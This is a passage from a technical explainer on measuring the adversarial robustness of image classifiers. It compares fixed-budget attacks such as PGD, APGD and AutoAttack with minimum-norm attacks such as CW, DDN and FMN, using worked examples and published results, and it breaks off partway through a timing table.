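A common budget makes results comparable. RobustBench can rank 98 CIFAR-10 models because each has a score for the same attack at 8/255. If each research group chose its own budgets, readers could hardly compare their results, and a group could pick the budget that makes its model look best. A published curve still allows the comparison, because anyone can read the accuracy at 8/255 from it.

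A more practical objection to measuring the whole curve is the computation it takes. AutoAttack needs a separate run for each budget, and one run can take thousands of queries. Risse and colleagues recommend curves as the standard tool but list the heavy computation as a limitation of their approach. The objection is much weaker for attacks that search directly for the smallest perturbation, because the distances they find in one run give every point on the curve.

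A stated budget also makes a claim testable. Dong and colleagues describe a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the budget is part of the capabilities. If a developer claims protection up to 8/255, failure at 16/255 does not refute the claim. Testability is the best reason to report a reference budget, but it holds only if someone can justify the number. Risse and colleagues found no published justification for the customary values.

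Training for a fixed target can also distort the models. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) warns that adversarial training may overfit to one perturbation size. Developers could then get a high score by pushing the minimal distances just past the test budget, as in model B. A curve can reveal this kind of overfitting. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of it in models for handwritten digits and clothing images, where the slope of the curve changed near 0.1, the budget used in training.

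### Objections to large budgets and to lp norms

A large perturbation may change what an image shows, and a model that then changes its answer has made no mistake. To find where this must happen, Risse and colleagues measured the smallest l-infinity distance between images of different classes. It was 0.27 (about 69/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 (about 18/255) for a set of German traffic signs. They treat these distances as the point where every classifier must trade accuracy against robustness.

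The limit is half the distance between the two closest images with different labels. An even blend of the two is equally far from both, and the model can give it only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the pair. That puts the limit at about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and 9/255 for the traffic signs. The TRADES reversal at 38/255 is beyond it. Just above the limit, only the closest pair is affected, but people may lose track of the true class on other images at much smaller budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy levels off near 90% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of only 8/255.

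The right-hand side of the graph is still useful for checking the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the axis until accuracy reaches 0%. If a model seems to remain accurate at budgets large enough to erase the image, the attack has probably failed. To compare defences, the evaluator can measure the area only up to a budget where the labels are still trustworthy. This means choosing a budget again, and as A and B show, the models' ranking can depend on that choice.

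Real attackers do not measure their changes in l2, and changes are more noticeable in some parts of an image than in others. This objection to lp norms applies to a single budget as much as to a curve. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that l2 attacks are not especially realistic for images, but defend them as a basic case with clear geometry, suited to both theory and experiment.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* contains a stronger reply. Perturbations with a small lp norm are often invisible to people, so a model that withstands all invisible changes must withstand those too. If every change within a budget is invisible, the robust accuracy at that budget is an upper limit on accuracy under all invisible changes, including slight shifts of the whole image, which can have a large lp norm. A low curve at small budgets is therefore evidence of a real weakness, but a high one doesn't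 show whether the model withstands the other kinds of change.

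## Why a maximum-confidence attack gives one budget per run

Measuring a whole security curve takes a lot of computation, mainly because the most common attacks need a separate run for each perturbation budget. The evaluator fixes the budget before the run, and the attack searches within it for the perturbation that makes the model most confidently wrong. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) call these maximum-confidence attacks in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*.

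### Projected gradient descent

For an image x with true class y, the attack tries to solve a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Here x′ is the perturbed image, d is the number of colour values, and L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the true class. The perturbation's size appears only as a limit, so a change of 3/255 has no advantage over one of 8/255 if the budget allows both.

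The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. For an l-infinity budget, it repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back into the permitted set. Each update has four parts:

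1. A forward and a backward pass give the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
2. Every value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection pulls any value that is now more than ε from its original back to that limit.
4. Clipping returns any value below 0 or above 1 to the valid range.

The earlier four-pixel image has values of 100, 150, 200 and 50. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness steps, the step size is 3, and the gradient's signs for the first two updates brighten the first and last pixels and darken the other two. The total changes are then +6, −6, −6 and +6. If the sign for the third pixel now flips, the next update brings the totals to +9, −9, −3 and +9, which projection cuts to +8, −8, −3 and +8. Clipping has no effect here, but a pixel that started at 5 could only have darkened to 0.

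Under an l2 budget, projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead. If the perturbation's size is 0.6 and the budget is 0.5, projection multiplies every change by 0.5/0.6.

PGD can start from the original image or from a random point within the budget, and evaluators often run it several times from different points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 random starts for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses.

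### What APGD changes

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD often levelled off too early, whichever fixed step size they chose. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs. It also adds momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.

The first step size is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. APGD then adjusts the step size at set checkpoints, which come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps in a run of 100. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts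 at 16/255 and would end at a sixteenth of 1/255 if every checkpoint halved it.

Every quantity in this schedule depends on ε or the number of steps, so the evaluator has no step size to tune and APGD fits its entire search to one budget.

The second change concerns the loss. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which for logits z₁, …, z_K is

CE = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

For the cat photograph with logits of 4.1, 3.2 and −1.0, the loss is about 0.35. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the model's probability for cat becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The defence's gradients were zero for almost every colour value, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

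They proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin. For the cat photograph, the loss is −0.9/5.1, or about −0.18, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 does not change it. After the perturbation that turned the prediction to dog, it is 0.3/4.7, or about 0.06. A positive value always means a misclassification.

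AutoAttack uses a version aimed at a chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The denominator has to change because the original one would keep the loss for a correctly classified image at −1 whenever t was the third-ranked class.

Croce and Hein compared the methods on 43 models built to resist l-infinity attacks. The table gives the average robust accuracy, which is lower for stronger attacks. The PGD row shows the version with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which most often did best.

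| | Cross-entropy | Negative margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The adaptive step size lowers the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while replacing cross-entropy lowers it by 4.4 to 5.5. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture therefore holds fairly well for the step rule, but a search that does well on one loss can still miss many misclassifications.

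### What one run at 8/255 establishes

If an attack succeeds on an image with a perturbation of size s, the model fails on that image at every budget of s or more. A smaller perturbation might also work.

If the attack fails at ε, it may still succeed at a larger budget, which allows perturbations outside the range it searched. The failure suggests that the image withstands every budget up to ε, but would prove it only if the attack were perfect.

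In the ten-input example, with minimal distances of 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 31 in units of 1/255, a perfect attack at 8/255 defeats four of the nine correctly classified inputs, so robust accuracy is 0.5. The evaluator also knows the clean accuracy, 0.9. Given only these two values, accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 at budgets between 0 and 8/255, and anywhere from 0 to 0.5 at larger budgets.

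PGD does not minimise perturbation size, so in the perturbation it returns for each defeated input, at least one colour value usually reaches the limit. If all four perturbations have size 8/255, a curve drawn from them stays at 0.9 until 8/255 and then drops to 0.5. This curve is a valid upper bound, but it adds nothing to the two known figures. Shrinking each perturbation until the correct label returns would give smaller distances with a few extra forward passes, but it would search only along the direction found for the larger budget.

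### Grids of budgets

The simplest way to build a curve is to repeat the attack at several budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Scionis and colleagues used ten budgets per model to compare AutoAttack with minimum-norm attacks. Nine were percentiles of the distances their own attacks had found, and the tenth was the standard budget. Using percentiles places the points where the curve is falling, but the distances needed to compute them already give a curve.

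The AutoAttack curve joins its ten points with straight lines. In the ten-input example, a line from 0.5 at 8/255 to 0.2 at 16/255 gives 0.35 at 12/255, where the true value is 0.3. At 8.5/255 it gives 0.48, below the true value of 0.5. Interpolation can therefore underestimate robust accuracy, which an attack itself never does. Keeping each measured value until the next tested budget avoids this but makes the curve coarser.

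An evaluator can save runs by starting with the smallest budget and dropping each input once an attack on it succeeds. With perfect attacks at 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, the ten-input example needs nine runs at the first budget, then seven, five and two. That makes 23 single-input runs, compared with 36 if every correctly classified input goes through all four budgets. Dropping inputs also stops the measured curve from rising, which could otherwise happen if an attack at 8/255 missed a perturbation found at 4/255.

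### A binary search for each input

A binary search chooses each input's next budget based on the last result. Suppose the search range is 0 to 32/255 for the input whose minimal distance is 11/255. The attack succeeds at 16/255, fails at 8/255, succeeds at 12/255, fails at 10/255 and succeeds at 11/255. After these five runs, the minimal distance is known to be above 10/255 and at most 11/255.

Each run halves the remaining range, so k runs narrow a range of width R to R/2ᵏ. For a range of 32/255, five runs reach a resolution of 1/255, and ten reach about 0.03/255. A grid with a spacing of 1/255 has 32 budgets, from 1/255 to 32/255. If an input survives all five runs, the last at 31/255, the evaluator still needs a run at 32/255 to check that its distance lies within the range.

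Real attacks make the search less reliable. If the attack wrongly fails at 8/255 on the input whose true distance is 5/255, the search moves to larger budgets and never goes back below 8/255. It then reports a distance above 8/255, which is still an upper bound because the attack found a real misclassification within it.

Dong and colleagues used searches of this kind for the maximum-confidence attacks in their benchmark, and the appendix to the conference version, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, gives the settings. For an attack that takes a single gradient step, they first ran a line search over budgets and then refined the result with a binary search. The line search probably helps because one large step can overshoot a region of misclassification that a smaller step would reach, so an attack that succeeds at one budget may fail at a larger one.

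For the basic iterative method, which is close to PGD without random starts, they ran a binary search over budgets, with 20 attack steps at each budget. The step size was 0.15ε, so the attack could reach the edge of the budget in seven steps and use the other 13 to improve the perturbation.

### Counting the queries

Repeated runs of a maximum-confidence attack give the same kind of result as a minimum-norm attack, with a distance found for each input and a curve drawn from those distances. With exact attacks and a fine enough search, the two curves would be identical. The two methods differ in how much computation they need, and the size of that difference depends on the attack and search the evaluator uses.

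A 100-step APGD run with two queries per step takes 200 queries per image, so testing ten budgets takes 2,000. If those budgets divide the inputs into equal groups, dropping each input once it is defeated cuts the average to about six runs, or 1,200 queries. A five-run binary search takes 1,000 queries.

Scionis and colleagues allow each minimum-norm attack 1,000 queries for its whole curve. A coarse binary search with APGD can stay within that limit, but it gives distances only to the nearest 1/255. Using the same number of queries does not mean the two methods find equally good distances.

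The gap is far larger for AutoAttack. It uses up to 7,566 queries per image at each budget, so a ten-point grid could need 75,660 queries for an image that withstands every attack. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report times of about 115 and 177 hours for evaluating the two leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with AutoAttack on one V100 graphics processor. At 115 hours each, ten runs would take about 48 days.

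### The advantage of staying at one budget

With a fixed budget, the attack can use all its steps to test whether it can cause a misclassification within that budget, and it can stop at the first one. Under Cinà and colleagues' limit of 2,000 queries, PGD could take 1,000 steps at one budget or 100 at each of ten.

The number of attack steps can greatly change the measured accuracy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image models at a fixed l2 perturbation budget of 0.25. "Budget" in their title means the number of attack steps. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct predictions under 10 steps of PGD but only 8.4% under 200. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2 points with the same increase in steps. An evaluator who spreads a fixed number of steps over more perturbation budgets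 may therefore get a more detailed curve that is much too high for some models and about right for others.

The longer attack raised the total computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, so Huang and colleagues looked for a way to decide which models need it. Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict the later drop (rank correlation −0.006). A better predictor was how much further the 10-step attack had lowered the margin than a single gradient step, scaled by the drop that the gradient predicted (correlation 0.811). All 11 models chosen by this measure were among the 17 that later lost at least 20 points, compared with five when choosing by accuracy.

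Others save time by weakening the standard test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an AutoAttack evaluation with 40 steps instead of 100, a quarter of the test images and one of the four attacks left out. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. This difference is small enough for comparing models under the same reduced test, but it could reorder closely ranked models if someone compared the figures with the leaderboard's.

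Pan and colleagues instead changed the search. Their Constraint Relaxation Attack lets the perturbation exceed the budget for part of the run, to try to escape places where ordinary PGD gets stuck. For a budget of 8/255, the limit is 12/255 for the first ten steps. It then returns to 8/255, apart from one step at 4/255 that shrinks the perturbation. The cycle repeats every 30 steps with smaller departures from the budget. After each step, the attack clips a copy of the perturbed image to the 8/255 budget and checks whether the model misclassifies it, so every success stays within the original budget.

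This attack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models. On average, it needed 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast adversarial training methods, uses it to supplement PGD and AutoAttack.

If those savings held at every budget, a ten-point curve would take about a quarter of the forward passes and two-thirds of the backward passes of one AutoAttack run. But Pan and colleagues tested only the standard budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. At smaller budgets the attack fails on more images and has to run to the end on each of them, so the savings could be smaller.

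## How a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an input, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a perturbation budget. The attack returns the size of the smallest such perturbation it finds. A test set of 1,000 images gives 1,000 distances, and the evaluator can compute robust accuracy at any budget by counting the distances larger than that budget.

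### The minimum-norm problem

For an input x with true class y, Scionis and colleagues state the problem as

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

A maximum-confidence attack limits the size of the perturbation and optimizes for misclassification, while a minimum-norm attack requires misclassification and minimizes the size. PGD can enforce a size limit by projection because there is a simple formula for the nearest point within a budget. There is no such formula for the nearest misclassified image, which is what a minimum-norm attack is trying to find. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason why the closest adversarial example is harder to find than the worst one in a fixed region.

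An attack may aim at one class to guide its search, but any misclassified point it finds along the way is still a valid solution.

The two requirements conflict, because a larger perturbation makes misclassification easier. Minimum-norm attacks differ mainly in how they handle this conflict.

### Penalty methods and the search for a constant

One approach is to add the two requirements together and minimise the sum. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2014, and the best-known later version is the Carlini–Wagner attack, or CW, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In its l2 form, when any wrong class will do, CW minimises

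‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin at x + δ, 0).

The second term is zero once the model misclassifies the image. The constant c sets how heavily a positive margin is weighted relative to the size of the perturbation.

A small linear model shows why c matters. Suppose an input has two values and a margin of 1, and the margin changes at rates of 3 and 4 as the values change. The steepest direction lowers the margin by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of l2 distance, so the minimal distance is 1/5 = 0.2. For a perturbation of size t in that direction, CW's objective is t² + c(1 − 5t) until t reaches 0.2, and this expression is smallest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at 0.1 and the label does not change. With c = 0.08 or more, it reaches the boundary at 0.2. If the margin were 10 instead of 1, the smallest c that works would be 0.8, so the right value depends on the input.

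In a real network, too large a constant c is also a problem. The attack's first steps then follow the direction that reduces the margin fastest, almost regardless of the perturbation's size, so the final perturbation is larger than necessary. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, CW rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations.

CW therefore searches for the smallest constant that works for each image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used 20 binary-search steps of 10,000 optimiser iterations each, or 200,000 iterations per image. When Rony and colleagues ran CW on MNIST, the best constants ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, and adversarially trained models often needed higher ones. A single constant for the whole test set would make some distances too large and fail to cause misclassification on other images.

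The choice of misclassification term also affects how small a perturbation the attack finds. The 2016 paper compared seven versions. The best, based on the margin, found perturbations about a third as large as those found with the worst, cross-entropy, which most earlier attacks had used.

CW treats pixel values as continuous and rounds them to whole brightness steps afterwards. The smallest misclassifying perturbation takes the image just past the decision boundary, so rounding can restore the correct label. In the 2016 paper, the attack then adjusts one pixel value at a time to make the image misclassified again. Many later evaluations skip the rounding and report distances for images that an 8-bit file could not store exactly.

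### Boundary methods

Other attacks estimate where the decision boundary is and move towards it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an early and very fast one. DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current image and takes the shortest step that would reach the boundary if that were true. With two classes, and f for the difference between their scores, the step is

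xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

In the linear example, this changes the two values by −3/25 and −4/25, which is a step of exactly 0.2. In a real network the estimate is slightly wrong, so DeepFool repeats the step until the label changes. This usually takes fewer than four steps.

DeepFool trades accuracy for speed. It stops at the first misclassified image, which may be well past the boundary. Its successive steps can also point in different directions, so their sum may not be the shortest route. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shrank DeepFool's perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network and found that most still caused misclassification at about 90% of their original size. Their attack, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes and then keeps only the part of the perturbation that is perpendicular to the boundary there. If this restores the correct label, the attack repeats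 both stages. On a CIFAR-10 model, the median l2 distance was 0.15 with DeepFool and 0.10 with SuperDeepFool, so a security curve drawn from DeepFool's distances would have put the median 50% too high. SuperDeepFool needed 32 gradient computations, compared with 14 for DeepFool.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack also uses a linear estimate of the boundary, but it combines the step from the current image with one from the original image to keep the search from drifting away from the original. A version of FAB is the third attack in AutoAttack, so the standard test at one budget already includes a minimum-norm attack. AutoAttack only checks whether the perturbation fits the budget and discards its norm.

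The Brendel–Bethge attack (BB) starts from an image that the model already assigns to a wrong class, such as a test image from another class. It runs ten steps of binary search between this image and the original to get close to the decision boundary. It then follows the boundary towards the original, solving a small optimisation problem at each step to find the best move within a limited radius.

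### Methods that adjust their own budget

Rony and colleagues proposed a simpler attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). Each step is much like a PGD step within an l2 budget, but the budget changes after every step. DDN multiplies the budget by 1 + γ if the model still classifies the image correctly and by 1 − γ if the model misclassifies it. It then takes a gradient step and rescales the whole perturbation to the new budget.

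DDN needs no constant to balance perturbation size against misclassification, because the gradient determines the direction and the success or failure of the last step determines the size. Near the boundary, DDN alternates between success and failure. Each pair of one increase and one decrease multiplies the budget by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², so the budget falls slightly each time and the attack tests ever smaller perturbations.

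Rony and colleagues report that DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under 10 minutes, while CW took more than 35 hours, and that DDN found smaller perturbations when any wrong class counted as a success. However, DDN works only for l2. Multiplying a perturbation by 0.95 reduces its l2 size by 5% but doesn't change its l0 size, which is the number of values it changes.

### Lagrangian, primal-dual and sparse methods

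Lagrangian methods keep CW's weighted sum but adjust the weight during the run instead of restarting with a new one. The weight on misclassification rises while the model still classifies the input correctly and falls once it doesn't. ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, does this for several distance measures. PDPGD, a primal-dual attack, alternates between updating the perturbation and updating the weight. It handles the norm in a separate step because some norms have no gradient at zero.

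The l0 norm counts the changed values, and this count jumps by whole units, so its gradient can't guide the attack. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation and sets very small changes to zero so that only a few values differ from the original.

### FMN line by line

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, or FMN, extends DDN's approach to the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Pintor and colleagues set it out in 19 lines. With L for the margin, the version that accepts any wrong class does the following:

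1. Line 1 starts with no perturbation, a budget of zero and a best distance of infinity.
2. Line 2 begins a loop of K steps. Line 3 computes the gradient of the margin at the current image, and line 4 sets γ, the rate at which the budget may change in this step.
3. Lines 5 to 12 update the budget (the ε-step). They also save the current perturbation if it causes a misclassification and is no larger than the best one so far.
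4. Lines 13 and 14 set the step size α and move the perturbation by α in the direction that lowers the margin fastest (the δ-step).
5. Line 15 projects the perturbation onto the new budget, line 16 clips pixel values to the valid range, and line 17 stores the new image.
6. Line 18 closes the loop, and line 19 returns the image with the best perturbation.

If the model misclassifies the unmodified image, FMN saves a perturbation of size zero in the first step, so the distance found for that image is zero, as the security curve requires.

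**Estimating the distance to the boundary.** Until FMN has found its first misclassification, line 6 sets the budget to

εₖ = ‖δₖ₋₁‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This is the size of the current perturbation plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. The gradient norm ‖∇L‖_q measures how fast the margin can fall per unit of perturbation, where q depends on the norm used for the budget and is 2 for l2 and 1 for l-infinity. For a linear classifier, the estimate reduces to the earlier formulas for the distance to the boundary.

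In the linear example, with a margin of 1 and weights (3, 4), the l2 estimate is 1/√(3² + 4²) = 0.2. The l-infinity estimate is 1/(3 + 4) = 1/7 ≈ 0.143. Lowering both values by 1/7 reduces the margin by 3/7 + 4/7 = 1, to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model unless a pixel reaches the end of its valid range, but for a deep network it is only a first guess, which FMN recalculates at each step until the label changes. If the gradient is almost zero, the formula gives a very large budget, and the search continues with practically no size limit.

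**The ε-step near the boundary.** After the first success, FMN changes the budget in the same way as DDN. Suppose the minimal distance is 0.30, the current budget is 0.36 and γ is 5%. Suppose also that whenever the budget is large enough, the attack succeeds with a perturbation that uses all of it.

| Budget | Misclassified? | Next budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.360 | yes | 0.360 × 0.95 = 0.342 |
| 0.342 | yes | 0.325 |
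| 0.325 | yes | 0.309 |
| 0.309 | yes | 0.293 |
| 0.293 | no | 0.293 × 1.05 = 0.308 |
| 0.308 | yes | 0.292 |

The best distance falls by a quarter of a percent over the last two steps, from 0.309 to 0.308. If γ stayed at 5%, the attack would need about 20 more steps to get close to 0.300. After a success, FMN also never sets the next budget above the best distance, because it has already found an adversarial example within that budget.

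**The δ-step and projection.** FMN divides the gradient by its l2 norm before multiplying it by α, so the step length does not depend on how steep the margin is. For l-infinity and l2, it then projects the perturbation onto the budget as PGD does. For l0, it keeps as many of the largest changes as the budget allows and sets the rest to zero. For l1, it projects with a known fast algorithm. FMN leaves a perturbation unchanged if it is already within the budget, whereas DDN always rescales it to fill the budget.

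Dividing the gradient by its l2 norm works less well for l-infinity attacks. A step of l2 size 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about 0.018, or 4.6/255. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for l-infinity, and 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms. With such large steps, projection cuts most changes back to the limit. This has nearly the same effect as PGD's rule of moving every value by the same amount.

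**Cosine decay.** Both γ and α shrink during the run. For γ the formula is

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(kπ/K)).

If γ falls from 5% to 0.01% over 1,000 steps, it is about 2.5% after 500 steps and 0.13% after 900. The early steps can quickly correct a poor budget, and the last ones change a budget of 0.30 by only about 0.00003.

FMN returns the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because the budget moves back and forth across the boundary and the last image may well be one that the model classifies correctly. Cinà and colleagues found that many attack implementations return only the last image, so their benchmark tracks the best image itself.

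FMN is not guaranteed to find the minimal distance. It settles where no small change of direction would shorten the perturbation, but another part of the boundary may be closer. Pintor and colleagues therefore include an optional second start from an already misclassified image, which can lead the search to a different part of the boundary.

### One distance per input is enough

Once the attack has returned a found distance for each input, the evaluator sorts the distances and, for each budget ε, counts how many exceed it, as with minimal distances. An input counts as robust at every budget smaller than its found distance and as a failure at all others.

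The ten inputs from earlier have minimal distances of 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 31, in units of 1/255. An attack might find distances of 0, 1, 3.2, 5.1, 6.4, 9, 12.5, 14.3, 20.6 and 33.

| Budget ε | True ρ(ε) | Estimate from found distances |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12/255 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 16/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 32/255 | 0 | 0.1 |

Seven of the ten found distances are too large, but the estimate is wrong at only two of these five budgets. An overestimated distance affects the curve only at budgets between the input's minimal distance and its found distance. The estimate at 12/255 is too high because the seventh input fails from 11/255 onwards, but its found distance is 12.5/255.

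If a reader later asks for the accuracy at a budget of 6/255, the evaluator can recount from the list of distances without running the model again. The list also gives the median distance and the area under the curve. However, it covers only one norm, and a perturbation that is nearly minimal in l2 may be far from minimal in l0, so four norms require four runs.

If the attack fails to make the model misclassify an input, that input's distance is infinite and the curve levels off above zero, which usually means the attack is faulty.

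### What "one run" includes

"One run" means that the evaluator starts the attack once per input, without choosing a budget. That run can still involve a lot of computation. CW's run with 20 constants contains 20 complete optimisations, much as a binary search with APGD contains a complete attack for each budget it tries.

FMN also tries many budgets, up to one per step, but each step continues from the previous step's perturbation instead of starting over. If an image's label changes at a budget of 0.342, that perturbation needs only a small correction for a budget of 0.325. FMN can therefore find a distance in about as many steps as a long attack takes at one budget.

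Reported results often combine several runs. In their main comparison, Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation. They ran FMN with two initial values of γ, three step sizes and two starting points, which makes 12 runs of 1,000 steps each. A single FMN run will probably give somewhat larger distances.

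Steps also differ in how much computation they need. DeepFool and FAB compute gradients for all classes at each step, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues found implementations of FAB and CW that make two backward passes where one would be enough. They also found that most versions of CW run 10,000 steps for each of several constants by default, so they had to shorten the search to fit their limit of 2,000 queries.

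Papers also differ in what they count as a query. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes, so 1,000 steps of FMN are 1,000 queries in their paper but 2,000 by Scionis and colleagues' count.

### FMN's results in 2021

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with CW, DDN, BB and FAB on four MNIST models and three CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. They measured the median distance each attack found after 1,000 queries, first with the best settings for each image and then with the same settings for all images.

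The table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 model that Rony and colleagues trained against l2 attacks. The first figure in each cell is the median with settings chosen per image, and the second is the median with one setting for all images. A dash marks a combination that Pintor and colleagues did not test.

| Norm | FAB | BB | CW | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | – | 13 / 32 | – | – | 14 / 16 |
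| l1 | 8.79 / 20.48 | 8.62 / 17.13 | – | – | 8.26 / 9.52 |
| l2 | 0.94 / 1.06 | 0.91 / 1.10 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| l-infinity | 0.025 / 0.029 | 0.024 / 0.029 | – | – | 0.024 / 0.024 |

When settings are chosen per image, the attacks find similar distances. With the same setting for every image, as most evaluators would use them, the l1 distances found by FAB and BB roughly double, while FMN's rise by 15%. FMN's clearest advantage is therefore that it depends less on careful tuning, at least for l0 and l1; for l2, DDN did just as well.

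The gap between attacks was much larger on some models. On an MNIST model trained for provable l-infinity robustness, BB needed to change a median of 94 pixels and FMN only 5, even with settings chosen for each image. An l0 curve from BB alone would have made this model look far more resistant to sparse changes than it is. In l2, DDN did better than FMN on the same model, with a median perturbation size of 0.79 compared with 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images may have slowed FMN's first steps.

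FMN's steps were also fast. On the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, an l-infinity query took 25 milliseconds for FMN, 61 for BB and 85 for FAB. For l2, CW, BB, DDN and FMN all took between 24 and 27 milliseconds.

To measure how fast each attack converges, Pintor and colleagues counted the queries it needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 queries. They write that FMN rarely needs more than 100. It needed more than 100 in 13 of 56 combinations of model, norm and type of attack, and ten of these involved the same two MNIST models, both built to resist l-infinity attacks. The longest took 631 queries. The measure favours an attack that gets stuck early, since it compares each attack only with its own final result.

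A minimum-norm attack could be at a disadvantage at any particular budget. If the question is only whether a model withstands perturbations of 8/255, lowering the smallest perturbation found for an image from 3.2/255 to 3/255 is wasted effort. Pintor and colleagues tested this by comparing the success rates of FMN and PGD at fixed budgets, running each attack for 1,000 queries on two ordinary ImageNet networks.

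| Budget | Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, 1.0 | PGD | 31.4% | 30.4% |
| | FMN | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| l2, 0.15 | PGD | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| | FMN | 65.8% | 66.2% |
| l-infinity, 0.0004 | PGD | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| | FMN | 55.2% | 49.0% |

FMN matched or beat PGD in all six cases, so searching for distances did not make it less effective here. But PGD used a fixed step size chosen on 20 images, and the comparison did not include APGD, which Croce and Hein had published a year earlier. The networks also had no defences, which is why the budgets are so small. The l-infinity budget is about a tenth of one brightness step, and rounding to whole steps would erase such a perturbation.

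The paper also reports that FMN lowered the robust accuracy of the l2-trained CIFAR-10 model to 65.5% at a budget of 0.5, compared with 66.4% in the best earlier evaluation. With 1,000 test images, a difference of 0.9 points is within sampling error.

### Timing FMN against repeated APGD runs

Mura and colleagues later compared FMN with a binary search that uses APGD. Their version of FMN leaves out the initial estimate of the distance to the boundary and does not limit the perturbation's size until the first misclassification. They found that the estimate helps in the early steps but makes little difference to the final distances. For l-infinity, their version moves each input value by the sign of its gradient, as PGD does.

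The test used 128 CIFAR-10 images and a defended ResNet-18. The APGD search covered budgets from 0 to 32/255 in five steps, separately for each image. Both attacks ran once with cross-entropy and once with the DLR loss.

| Attack | Time, cross-entropy | Time, DLR | Median found distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN with tuned settings | 4.8 s | 5.3 s | 0.053 |
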